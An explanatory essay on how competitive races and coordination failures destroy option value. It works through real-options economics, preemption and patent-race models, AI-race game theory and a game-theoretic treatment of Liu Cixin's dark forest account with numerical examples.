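# How competitive races and coordination failures close off future options

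## What is option value, and how can a race destroy it?

A race is a contest in which each party gains by arriving before its rivals. Firms race for patents, states race for weapons, and fishing fleets race for a stock that will not last. In such contests, the parties can each act sensibly and still reach an outcome that all of them like less than another they could have reached together. Economists call this a coordination failure. Racing parties also tend to lose the time to find out what they are doing. A rival's haste can push a government or a company into a permanent step before anyone knows whether the step is a good one. Since the 1970s, economists have had a way to measure this loss, called option value, which is the additional value of keeping a choice open until one knows more, compared with acting now.

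### The price of waiting

The concept of option value grew out of decisions about land and roads. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when it makes sense to develop a wild area if nobody yet knows what it would be worth untouched. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if the planner is not averse to risk. An irreversible step here is one that is impossible or too expensive to undo. Irreversibility is a matter of degree, since a cleared forest may grow back, though with a different ecology.

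Suppose, for example, that a project cannot be undone once begun, and will turn out to be worth +100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4. Acting now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, so the project passes a conventional cost-benefit test. But suppose that waiting one period reveals which kind of project it is and reduces the gain from 100 to 90. The party then goes ahead only if the project is good, and otherwise gets zero. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 90 = 54, and the option value is 54 − 20 = 34.

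That 34 is the 40 that waiting saves on average minus the 6 it gives up. Waiting saves 40 because the party has a 0.4 probability of avoiding a loss of 100, and it gives up 6 because the party has a 0.6 probability of getting 90 instead of 100. Acting at once would be better only if delay reduced the gain by more than two thirds, rather than by a tenth as it does here.

The result depends on three conditions, and the same numbers show why each is necessary:

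- Uncertainty. If the project were sure to yield 100, waiting would only turn 100 into 90.
- Irreversibility. If the party could cancel a bad project at no cost, acting now would be worth 60, which beats 54.
- The prospect of learning. If the wait revealed nothing, the party would face the same gamble with a smaller prize, worth 14 where it had been worth 20.

Let *D* be the future benefit of developing and *P* the future benefit of preserving, both unknown today. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the option value as E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*]), where E is the expected value. This is never negative, because a party that waits can pick the better course in each case that might arise, while a party that commits today has to pick the one that is better on average. In the example, the option value is 60 − 20 = 40, not counting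 the 6 for delay.

*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) showed that business investment follows the same logic. A firm that could build a factory holds something like a call option on a share, which is the right to buy the share at a set price at a time of the holder's choosing. Building uses up the option, so the option's value is one of the costs of building. The project above must therefore be worth at least 54 today, not just more than zero, to justify acting now.

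Fisher proved that the environmental model and the investment model are formally the same. In both, the right to postpone and the information the party will learn each have value only because of the other. A rival who may take the opportunity in the meantime threatens the party's freedom to postpone. The figure of 54 in the example depends on the unstated assumption that no such rival exists.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a 2026 model of how firms adopt AI, draws on earlier work by Adner and Levinthal to warn that not every decision that can be postponed is an option in the economic sense. To hold an option, a party needs a credible right to act later, a limit on what it can lose meanwhile, and a real decision still to make when the time comes. In the model, a firm can also take a course between acting and waiting by paying for a limited pilot, which teaches it things about its own organisation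 that it would not learn by waiting.

It is unclear how large option value (which environmental economists call quasi-option value) is in practice. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, reports only a handful of estimates. In one, uncertainty justified conserving more tropical forest in Costa Rica, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to price the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the compensation they implicitly required for deciding now instead of a year later was more than 75% of what they would pay on average. This evidence is too thin to support a general presumption in favour of delay, and anyone who argues for waiting should be able to say what waiting would reveal.

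Waiting is not always the cautious choice, either. In the OECD chapter's example of climate change, both spending on emissions cuts and the warming itself are irreversible. Postponing the spending allows more warming that cannot be undone.

### From one project to humanity's future

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to existential risks. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines these as risks that could bring intelligent life that began on Earth to a premature end, or permanently ruin most of its chances of developing well. The word "premature" is necessary because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe.

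Most of Bostrom's case rests on the number of future lives at stake, but his argument about option value does not. People today may be badly confused about what is valuable, and may be unable to imagine the best outcomes. If so, Bostrom argues, there is great option value in preserving, and if possible improving, humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it. All three conditions are present: deep uncertainty about aims, irreversible catastrophes, and the prospect that later generations will understand more. The last is the weakest, because Bostrom adds that people's values must not become corrupted along the way, and nothing guarantees that.

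The philosopher Toby Ord turned this idea into a sequence of steps in *The precipice* (2020). Humanity should first reach "existential security", which he defines as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". It should then hold a "long reflection" on which futures are best, and only then try to achieve one. The passages collected in the essay *What is existential security?* show why the risk has to keep falling. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If it began at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be over 90%.

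Ord also estimates the loss from delay, which in the small example was a tenth of the gain. Galaxies recede beyond reach every year, and a civilisation that waits loses them for good, but *The precipice* puts the yearly loss at about one part in five billion. A thousand years of reflection would lose one part in five million. A risk of 1% per century is roughly one part in ten thousand per year, about half a million times the loss from receding galaxies. Delay therefore loses little only if a civilisation is already safe, which is why Ord puts safety first.

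The figure depends on whose losses one counts. People alive now would not see the end of a thousand-year reflection, and for them the loss from postponing, for example, a cure for ageing is greater than one part in five billion. The review of *The Precipice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* argues that some of the philosophical questions affect what we should do now, so progress on them cannot wait for safety.

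### Four ways to lose an option

Ord describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". When studying races, it helps to separate the ways this can happen, because they call for different precautions.

The simplest way a race can destroy option value is by causing extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Either would leave nobody in a position to choose, and a single party's mistake may be enough to cause it.

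Under lock-in, people survive but can no longer bring about the better alternative, even though it may still be physically possible. Ord gives the example of a dystopia in which civilisation is intact but has no way out. Bostrom mentions a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. Lock-in may not look like a disaster when it happens, which makes it hard to guard against.

Depletion removes options gradually. Parties use up a resource that later choices would have needed, and no single withdrawal seems decisive. Overfishing is a familiar example. On a much larger scale, Bostrom cites Robin Hanson's scenario in which competing space colonisers burn up cosmic resources in a wasteful effort to get ahead of one another.

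The last way a race can destroy option value is by spreading a technology that nobody can take back. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball would be a discovery that is easy to use, does extremely widespread harm and has no effective defence. Nuclear weapons do not fit this description because they need fissile material, which is rare and expensive to make. Once someone draws a black ball, people lose the option of living in a world without it, even if nobody has yet used it to do damage.

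A single careful decision-maker could avoid much of this by going slowly. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), Ord says the problem would not be that hard in a "single player game", but if one country holds off, others may run ahead and produce a similar amount of risk. The value of waiting therefore depends on what others do, so analyzing it calls for game theory.

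### Two games that look alike

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, so a game can have more than one. An equilibrium also need not be anybody's favourite outcome.

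Now let two parties, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or to race. In the tables, 4 is a party's best outcome and 1 its worst, and A's number comes first. This is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to race. Each then gets 2, though both would have preferred the 3 they would each have got if both had held back.

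The assurance game, which some writers call a trust dilemma or stag hunt, differs in one respect. Each party now likes mutual restraint better than winning alone, so the 3s and 4s change places:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A wants to hold back if B does, but to race if B races, because holding back alone is the worst outcome. The game has two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race, and what each party expects of the other determines which one they reach.

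The trust A needs before holding back depends on the size of the payoffs, not only their order. If the numbers in the table measure real gains, A should hold back once it thinks B is at least 50% likely to do the same. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), an essay on a possible race between the United States and China to build superintelligent AI, uses payoffs that favor mutual restraint more heavily: 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a mutual race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. Here, a one-in-nine chance that the other side will hold back is enough.

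The two games need different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, trusting the rival doesn't help, because a party certain that its rival will hold back still gains by racing. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by imposing a penalty for racing that outweighs the prize. In an assurance game, the payoffs can stay as they are. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that it may be enough for one side to commit credibly to restraint if the other does too.

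Some contests are neither. If both parties prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, game theorists call the situation a deadlock, and there is no coordination failure to fix. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is built around a game of this kind. In each round, two players who both cut corners on safety earn more than two who both take care. Over the whole game, two careful players can expect 59 each, while two careless players could expect 68 each if there were no chance of accumulated risk wiping out their payoff. If that chance exceeds about 13%, both players would do better if they both took care, and the deadlock becomes a dilemma.

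Which game a real contest resembles therefore depends on its payoffs, and people who agree on the theory disagree about those. Critics of a pause in AI development, as Roussel and colleagues report them, hold that each state gains by continuing, whatever its rival does, which makes the contest a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* argues instead that superintelligence would be so dangerous, even to the state that built it first, that each side would rather nobody built it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, either view can be right, depending on how the harm from losing control compares with the advantage of winning. A government that mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for an assurance game risks holding back alone, while one that makes the opposite mistake may start a race that its rival would have been glad to avoid.

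## When does a rival make waiting worthless?

In the earlier example, waiting was worth 54 and acting at once was worth 20. Now suppose a rival takes the project with probability *q* during the wait, and the loser gets nothing. Waiting is then worth 54(1 − *q*) on average, which is more than 20 as long as *q* is below 34/54, or about 0.63. With a one-in-four chance of losing the project, waiting is still worth about twice as much as acting now. With a four-in-five chance, it is worth only about 11, so waiting for better information would be a mistake.

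This calculation treats the rival like the weather. In reality the rival chooses when to act, and it may be looking at the same numbers. Suppose two firms, A and B, can each act now or wait, and a coin toss decides who gets the project if they make the same choice:

| | B waits | B acts now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 27, 27 | 0, 20 |
| **A acts now** | 20, 0 | 10, 10 |

This is an assurance game, in which A should wait only if it thinks B is less than about 41% likely to act. The threshold is lower than 63% because a rival that waits still competes afterward.

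### How rivals push each other to act early

Most firms can act at any moment and watch each other, rather than choosing once between now and later. Preemption means acting earlier than one would like in order to act before a rival. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) found that when two firms can each adopt a new technology, the threat of preemption makes going first worth no more than going second, a result known as rent equalisation.

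A numerical example from Huisman, Kort and colleagues (2004), in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty*, shows how this happens. Two identical firms can each enter a new market by paying 100, which they cannot get back. Demand fluctuates but grows by 1.5% a year on average, and the interest rate is 5%. If demand is at level *Y*, a firm alone in the market earns 0.75*Y* a year, while two firms earn 0.5*Y* each. The firm that enters first is the leader and the other is the follower, whose best plan is to enter when demand reaches 12.32. Their formulas give these values, rounded to whole numbers:

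| Level of demand | Value of leading now | Value of following |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −4 | 9 |
| 6.26 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 39 | 28 |
| 12.32 | 76 | 76 |

A firm certain of going first would enter when demand reached about 8.2. At that point leading is worth much more than following, so its rival would do better to enter slightly earlier, at 8.1. The first firm would then prefer 8.0, and the two would keep moving earlier until they reached 6.26. Below that level the market is too small to justify the leader paying its 100, and each firm would rather let the other go first. One firm therefore enters at 6.26 and the other at 12.32, and neither would gain by swapping places.

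The race destroys only part of the value of waiting here. When demand is 6.26, the right to enter first whenever it chose would be worth about 22 to a firm, while the firm that enters first in the race gets 16.

The outcome can be worse if the opportunity appears suddenly, when demand is already at 8. Both firms then want to lead, but if both enter at once, each gets only 14. Huisman and colleagues calculate that without coordination this happens 28% of the time. The risk cancels the advantage of leading, so each firm can expect 28, the same as a follower. An agreement on who goes first would help, but the follower would want compensation, and the leader would have no reason to pay once it was in the market. Such deals between competitors may also be illegal.

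All this assumes that the rivals are evenly matched. If one firm's costs are high enough, it does not want to enter first, and the other can enter at its preferred time. Where preemption does occur, Huisman and colleagues find that the weaker firm can even benefit from a rise in its own costs. It becomes less of a threat, so the stronger firm enters later, and the weaker one keeps its existing profits for longer. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, showed that even a tiny head start can keep rivals out, depending on whether a firm that has fallen behind could still overtake.

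### Does it take many rivals, or only one?

Fudenberg and Tirole found that rent equalisation does not generally carry over from two firms to larger groups. One might still expect firms to wait less when they have more competitors, and Steven Grenadier published the best-known model of this in 2002.

In Grenadier's model, each firm can keep adding capacity as demand grows, rather than competing for a single prize. Every addition lowers the price that all firms receive. A monopolist bears all of the resulting loss in revenue on existing output, so it waits longer before adding capacity. A firm with a tenth of the market bears only about a tenth of that loss, so it has less reason to wait. As the number of firms rises, the value of waiting shrinks, until firms invest almost as soon as a project covers its cost.

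Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, found that Grenadier's equilibrium holds only if firms follow "open-loop" strategies, which means that each sticks to its investment plan whatever its rivals build. If firms can react to one another, a firm can gain by building a little sooner than planned. Its rivals then find the market fuller and put off their own expansion, so the early mover in effect takes over their opportunities to grow.

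Back and Paulsen also found an equilibrium for firms that can react to each other, in which the option to delay is worth nothing and every firm invests as soon as the expected profits cover the cost. Grenadier was right that competition erodes option value, but the erosion need not be gradual, and the number of competitors may not predict it well. A few firms that can take each other's opportunities may invest as early as many firms would. But this is one equilibrium of one kind of game, and in other games the ability to react makes firms wait longer.

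### Why rivals sometimes wait

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000; final version 2002) considers two firms that can each start research aimed at the same patent. Starting costs a fixed sum that the firm cannot recover. The firm then has the same chance of discovery in every period, while the value of the patent rises and falls.

If the first firm to start were sure to win, waiting would have no value. Each firm would try to start just before the other, and one would begin as soon as the project was worth doing at all. But research takes time, and a firm that starts second may still finish first. Once one firm has started, the other could lose the patent at any moment, so it has less reason to wait and soon joins in. From then on their chances are equal, so the first firm has gained only a short head start, and it has started a race both would have preferred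 to postpone.

If both firms foresee this, they may hold off until the patent is so valuable that research would be profitable even if they both started at once. They may then wait longer than a firm with no competitor would. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners, who stay in a pack for most of the race because anyone who breaks away will make the others speed up.

In a later paper, Weeds (2002), in *Real Options and Game Theory*, calculated what this means for the value of the opportunity. The project costs 100, and its expected returns only just cover that cost, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would value it at zero. Anything it is worth beyond that is option value. The table compares one firm that owns both research opportunities with two rivals that own one each:

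| Discovery rate per year | Volatility of the patent's value | Value to one owner | Combined value to two rivals | What the rivals do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 40 | 12 | preempt |
| 20% | 25% | 40 | 5 | preempt |
| 50% | 25% | 40 | 1 | preempt |
| 10% | 35% | 51 | 47 | delay |

A faster discovery rate makes a head start more valuable, because the leader is more likely to finish before the follower begins. At a discovery rate of 50%, rivalry destroys 97% of the option value. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable. When volatility rises from 25% to 35%, the value of waiting outweighs the head start, and the loss falls from 70% to 7%. The drop is this large because the firms switch from one kind of equilibrium to another. A modest error in estimating volatility could therefore lead to a badly wrong forecast of how rivals will behave.

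Firms also have more reason to wait if they already earn money from an older product. Huisman and colleagues modify their market example so that each firm has such a product, which earns 0.25*Y* a year, or 0.1*Y* if only the other firm has upgraded, and they keep the other numbers the same. Both firms now wait until demand reaches 24.6, almost four times the level at which the first firm entered the new market in the original example.

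Even under these conditions, the firms may not wait. Preemption remains an equilibrium alongside joint delay, and a firm that expects its rival to move early will still move early itself. Weeds assumes that the firms will settle on the equilibrium that is better for both. Huisman and colleagues add some support from work by Jacco Thijssen, who showed that joint delay in their model is also "risk dominant", roughly meaning that it is the safer choice for a firm unsure what the other will do. Experiments can test whether people actually choose it.

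In some cases the firms do not need to trust each other. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* analyses two firms that can invest repeatedly in a growing market. If demand is volatile enough, or grows almost as fast as the risk-free interest rate, the only equilibrium is for both to invest together, at the date best for society.

In Weeds's patent model, two cooperating firms would start one research programme fairly early and add the second only if the patent became much more valuable. Rivals who fear starting a race wait too long and then both start at once. Competition can therefore make research start too late as well as too early.

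### When it pays to go second

In the cases so far, going first has been an advantage. Huisman and Kort (2003), in *Strategic investment in technological innovations*, found that when better technologies are on the way, outcomes range from preemption to an advantage for the second mover.

Huisman and colleagues describe a version in which two firms can enter a market with today's technology or wait for a better one that will arrive at an unknown time. Each firm can invest only once, so a firm that enters early may later have to compete using an inferior product. If the better technology is unlikely to arrive soon, the firms ignore it and try to preempt each other as before. If it is likely enough to arrive soon, each firm would rather go second.

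Leading is worth less than following if the firms expect the better technology to arrive at a rate above (*r* − *µ*) × *a*/*b* per year. Here *r* is the interest rate, *µ* is the growth rate of demand, *a* is what the leader earns while it is alone, and *b* is how much more the follower earns than the leader once the follower has the better technology. With the interest and growth rates used earlier, *r* − *µ* is 3.5%. If *a* is 100 and *b* is 80, the threshold is about 4.4% a year, which corresponds to an average wait of 23 years.

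The result is a war of attrition, in which each firm wants the other to move first but both lose if neither moves. If the new technology is even more likely to arrive, both firms skip the current one. This only postpones the race, because they return to the original preemption game once the new technology arrives.

A follower can also learn from the leader. *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003) models two firms that receive imperfect signals about whether a project is good. The first to invest gets a larger share of the market, but its investment reveals whether the project is good, so the second never has to pay for a bad one. If the larger share is worth more than the information, the firms try to preempt each other. Otherwise, each waits for the other to take the risk.

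Whether the firms are in a war of attrition or a preemption game can change as signals arrive. A run of bad signals may end a war of attrition because neither firm wants to invest any more. A run of good signals may turn it into a preemption game because there is less left to learn from watching the leader. Better information therefore does not always slow a race down, since encouraging news about a technology can start one.

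### The conditions under which waiting loses its value

In all these models a failed project costs only the firm that undertook it, unlike in Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, where a disaster harms everyone. For private losses of this kind, whether a race destroys the value of waiting depends mainly on five things:

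- The size of the first mover's advantage, and how long it lasts. A leader that merely has the market to itself for a few years gains less than one whose customers would find it expensive to switch. In the extreme case, such as a gas or water network, there is room for only one supplier and the loser gets nothing. Weeds points out that the winner can then take its time over later investments, since nobody threatens it any more. Irreversibility works in both directions, because it makes mistakes more expensive but also makes a lead harder to reverse.

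- The follower's share. If a firm that loses the race can still get a fraction *s* of what the project would have been worth to it, waiting in the opening example is worth 54(1 − *q* + *qs*). When *s* is above about 0.37, waiting is better than acting now even if the rival is certain to go first.

- How rivals can respond. A fast response discourages early moves if it takes away the leader's gain, as when a second firm starts work on the same patent. If the rival's best response is to stay out, as in Back and Paulsen's equilibrium, being able to respond makes early moves more attractive. A rival that has no chance of catching up gives the leader little to fear.

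- The number of rivals. In the coin-toss version of the example, two firms that both wait can expect 27 each, which is more than the 20 either could get by acting alone. Three firms that all wait can expect only 18 each, so each would gain by acting first. If all three act at once, they get less than 7 each. The third firm turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, and trust is no longer enough to keep the firms waiting.

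- How much waiting teaches. Suppose the wait in the opening example had only a one-in-four chance of revealing whether the project was good. Waiting would then be worth 24 with no rival around, and a one-in-six chance of losing the project would be enough to cancel the benefit.

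## What does the dark forest account claim, and when would it hold?

The dark forest account comes from *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese science fiction writer Liu Cixin. It is meant to answer the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations in a universe so old and large. Unlike firms racing for a patent, which can usually see their rivals and risk only money, civilisations in this account don't know who else is out there, and those that lose are destroyed.

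The argument has four premises:

- Survival comes first. A civilisation will give up any other good to avoid extinction.
- Resources are finite. Civilisations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe does not.
- Nobody can verify intentions. Messages between stars take years or centuries, and a hostile civilisation can send the same friendly message as a peaceful one. Each side must also wonder what the other suspects. Liu calls this the chain of suspicion.
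- The weak can quickly become strong. A civilisation that looks primitive when its light sets out may have overtaken the observer by the time the light arrives. Liu calls this a technological explosion.

Liu concludes that every civilisation should stay silent and destroy any other it finds. *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2023) quotes a passage in which Liu compares civilisations to armed hunters creeping through a forest at night. A hunter who finds any other life can only "open fire and eliminate them".

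### The argument as a game

In *Dark Forest Theory*, Ou (2026) rebuilt the argument as a game and checked the proofs by computer. The first two premises are not enough to make conflict inevitable. Civilisations that put survival first in a finite universe could still live in peace if they could verify each other's intentions, if somebody enforced agreements, if attacks usually failed, or if they dealt with each other often enough to punish a betrayal. Ou's equations do not include finite resources, so scarcity matters in the model only if it makes others more likely to attack.

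Suppose civilisations A and B have found each other, and each can wait or strike. A strike succeeds 80% of the time. If it fails, it reveals the attacker, and the target strikes back with the same chance of success. Counting extinction as −100 and the cost of a strike as 1, Ou's formulas give these payoffs:

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −80, −17 |
| **A strikes** | −17, −80 | −17, −17 |

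A party that strikes dies only if its strike fails and the reply succeeds, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. Including the loss from carrying out the strike, its expected payoff is −17.

This is an assurance game. Both sides would rather leave each other alone, and A should strike only if it thinks the probability that B will strike is above 17/80, or about 21%. In Naudé's game, by contrast, striking is best whatever the other side does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. That game assumes that a strike never fails and that the striker gains even from killing a peaceful neighbour, because doing so removes a possible future threat.

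The threshold for striking is 1 − *q* + *K*/(*qM*), where *q* is the chance that a strike succeeds, *K* is its cost and *M* is the loss from extinction. With *M* at 100, it varies widely:

| Chance that a strike succeeds | Cost of a strike | Strike if the other side's chance of striking exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1% |
| 80% | 1 | 21% |
| 80% | 20 | 45% |
| 50% | 1 | 52% |
| 30% | 1 | 73% |

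If a strike takes few resources and never fails, almost any fear is enough to justify it. A greater dread of extinction (a larger *M*) does not have the same effect, because a failed strike also risks extinction, so the threshold never falls below 1 − *q*.

The chain of suspicion does not always drive peaceful civilisations to strike. Suppose 10% of civilisations strike whatever they find, and the rest strike only when their fear of being struck exceeds a threshold. If that threshold is 21% for all of them, a 10% risk gives no peaceful civilisation a reason to strike, and the chain stops there. If the initial risk is above 21%, they all strike at once. If each peaceful civilisation's chance of striking instead equalled its current fear, the risk would rise from 10% to 19%, then 27%, and eventually to certainty. Ou's original version concluded that the risk does rise to certainty, but a revision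 in September 2026 corrected this.

A technological explosion matters because it raises the initial risk. Suppose 5% of civilisations are hostile now, and 10% of the rest will become dangerous before anyone can check on them. The risk is then 14.5%, and mutual restraint is still an equilibrium. If 20% of the rest will become dangerous instead, the risk is 24%, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to strike. This calculation treats every civilisation that becomes able to destroy others as willing to do so, which Ou acknowledges is an extra assumption.

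Even where restraint is an equilibrium, it may not be the safer choice for a civilisation unsure what the other will do. With an initial risk of 10%, striking becomes safer than waiting when strikes succeed more than about 45% of the time.

The case for hiding needs much weaker assumptions. Suppose broadcasting makes discovery 10 percentage points more likely, and discovery makes destruction 5 points more likely. Broadcasting then adds half a percentage point to the risk of extinction, and a civilisation that puts survival first will not accept that for the sake of trade or conversation. Hiding is therefore better as long as some hostile civilisations exist and broadcasting makes discovery more likely. The calculation leaves out the ways contact might help a civilisation survive, for instance if a neighbour knew how to prevent some disaster.

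### Older versions of the same fear

Military planners had made similar arguments long before the novel. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with Aliens?*, recounts that in 1954 a study group of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed deliberately starting a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a serious threat. The group reasoned that if war was possible every year, it would come eventually, and it would be worse the later it came. Korhonen cites moral and political objections, and the near certainty that some Soviet bombs would get through, as reasons the United States did not follow this advice.

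In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked whether fear alone could cause such a war between two rational players who understood their situation. Each side's fear of what the other fears might act as a "multiplier" on a small initial risk of attack. In Ou's model this can happen, but only if the initial fear is large enough compared with the danger of striking and failing.

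In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed a related problem, the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A state that occupies a buffer zone may want only a secure border, but its neighbours see an army moving closer. The dilemma's severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, which *q* represents in Ou's model. A first strike cannot reliably destroy nuclear missiles on submarines, so these missiles reduce *q* and make it safer for both sides to wait.

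Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why states that can negotiate would ever fight. War wastes resources, so both sides would nearly always prefer some settlement to fighting. Suppose state A has an 80% chance of winning a war against state B over a prize worth 100, and fighting costs each side 10. A expects 70 from a war and B expects 10, so both would be better off with any split that gives A between 70 and 90.

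Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states might still fight. They may hide or exaggerate their strength, so that they disagree about who would win. Or they may face a commitment problem, where they can find a good bargain but cannot trust each other to keep it. Suppose B is growing and will soon be the one with an 80% chance of winning. B can then insist on at least 70, leaving A with at most 30. B can promise to take less, but it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. Unless B can hand over something worth 40 in advance, A does better to fight now.

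Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power explain preventive wars, preemptive attacks and conflicts over territory that affects future strength. This makes the technological explosion the most robust of Liu's premises. A may attack even if it knows exactly what B wants and B is not hostile, because B would still be willing to use its strength in later bargaining. An attack is more likely if a strike takes few resources, because the two sides gain less by avoiding a war that would waste little.

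### Would an attacker get away with it?

Korhonen argues that an attacker can escape punishment only if it finds all the targets that matter, hits them hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoids provoking anyone else. If the attacker is 95% sure of meeting each of these four conditions, its chance of punishment is still 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. At 90%, the chance is 34%.

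Distance makes such confidence hard to reach. Even if the galaxy held a million evenly spaced civilisations, they would be about 200 light years apart, so an attacker's information would be at least 400 years old when its weapons arrived. By then the victim might have settled other worlds. If 5,000 people survived and their numbers grew by 1% a year, there would be seven billion of them after about 1,400 years. (Korhonen gives 700 years, which would require growth of 2%.)

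Korhonen assumes the 95% figure. An 18.5% risk of punishment deters an attacker only if waiting is safer. If witnesses in the game above have a 20% chance of destroying anyone who strikes first, the threshold for striking rises from 21% to 42%. Witnesses therefore make a first strike much less attractive, but they don't rule it out.

More observers also mean more potential attackers. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) includes a game in which many civilisations discover a planet, and each wants it destroyed but would rather another civilisation did it. As the number of civilisations grows, the chance that at least one attacks does not fall to zero. If an attacker loses a tenth as much by striking as each civilisation gains from the planet's destruction, the chance approaches 90%.

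Jebari and Asker are more hopeful in *Saved by the Dark Forest* (2024). They argue that if humanity found one civilisation nearby, there would probably be many others it had not seen, and something must be keeping them all from attacking each other. They do not identify what that is, so it is hard to know whether it would protect a newcomer.

*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines sixteen treatments of the decision to strike and finds that ten assume the parties know everyone who could act. That assumption matters even where the case for striking is strongest, against a neighbour certain to keep attacking. In Dam's three-period example, a civilisation that strikes such a neighbour is alive at the start of 2.63 periods on average, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing. But unseen parties might punish the strike or help a civilisation that holds back. Striking is certain to give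 higher expected survival only if the chance that any of them acts is at most 44.5%. If the civilisation looks two hundred periods ahead, the limit falls to 4%.

Above the limit, striking may still be right, but arguing for it requires some view of what the unseen parties would do. Dam's result is not an argument for peace either, since unseen parties might also punish cooperation. In one example, cooperating with a reliable partner has a similar limit of 46%.

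Ou simulated many civilisations at once. The first simulation had a hundred civilisations, 10% of them hostile. Successful strategies spread through the population, and strikes succeeded 70% of the time. Broadcasting fell from 70% of civilisations to 5% or less, as the dark forest account predicts. But first strikes by peaceful civilisations almost disappeared too, because most of the civilisations they found had not noticed them and posed no danger. Striking persisted when 30% of civilisations were hostile, 95% of strikes succeeded and no other civilisation could see the strikes.

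In the second simulation, civilisations grew at different rates and worked out for themselves when to strike. Peaceful civilisations attacked 68% of those they found that were at most a fifth of their size, 1% of their equals and none that were larger. They attacked about as often when there were no hostile civilisations. Overall, they attacked about 36% of the civilisations they found, but this fell to 14% when strikes were more visible and to 1% when attackers had to give up a hundred times as much to strike. Ou chose these settings, so the results are evidence about which premises matter, not about the real universe. The results suggest that the danger comes mainly from strong parties that can attack weak ones unseen and with little loss to themselves.

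### Can they hide, expand or learn to trust each other?

A civilisation may not be able to hide. Noah Smith, in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, objects that Liu ignores very powerful telescopes, which could find a civilisation whether or not it broadcast. Korhonen adds that aliens searching for planets with life could have found Earth long ago, which would make it hard to explain why humanity is still here.

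Smith also asks who would exterminate anyone if everyone avoided building anything visible. This objection is weaker, because an attacker may not need to build anything very large. By Korhonen's figures, a one-tonne probe travelling at half the speed of light would hit with about half the energy of the world's nuclear arsenal.

Expanding might be safer than hiding, since one strike cannot easily destroy a civilisation that lives on many worlds. Naudé describes the argument that a civilisation staying at home risks losing resources to its neighbours, who may eventually overpower it. If this is right, some civilisations will compete for territory instead of hiding. But expansion is visible and looks threatening, and Naudé treats it as another reason to fear aliens.

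The silence of the sky does not show whether the dark forest account is true, because many of the more than 75 other explanations that Naudé counts also predict it. According to National Geographic's *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?*, experts consider the dark forest one of the less likely explanations.

Strangers can sometimes build trust by dealing with each other repeatedly. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a party that defects gains 1 immediately but loses 1 in every later round if the other side then stops cooperating. Restraint is therefore the better choice if each side values the next round at least half as much as the current one. For civilisations 200 light years apart, a round takes at least 400 years, so they would have to discount the future by less than about 0.17% a year. Very patient civilisations could meet that condition, and close neighbours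 could be less patient because their rounds are shorter.

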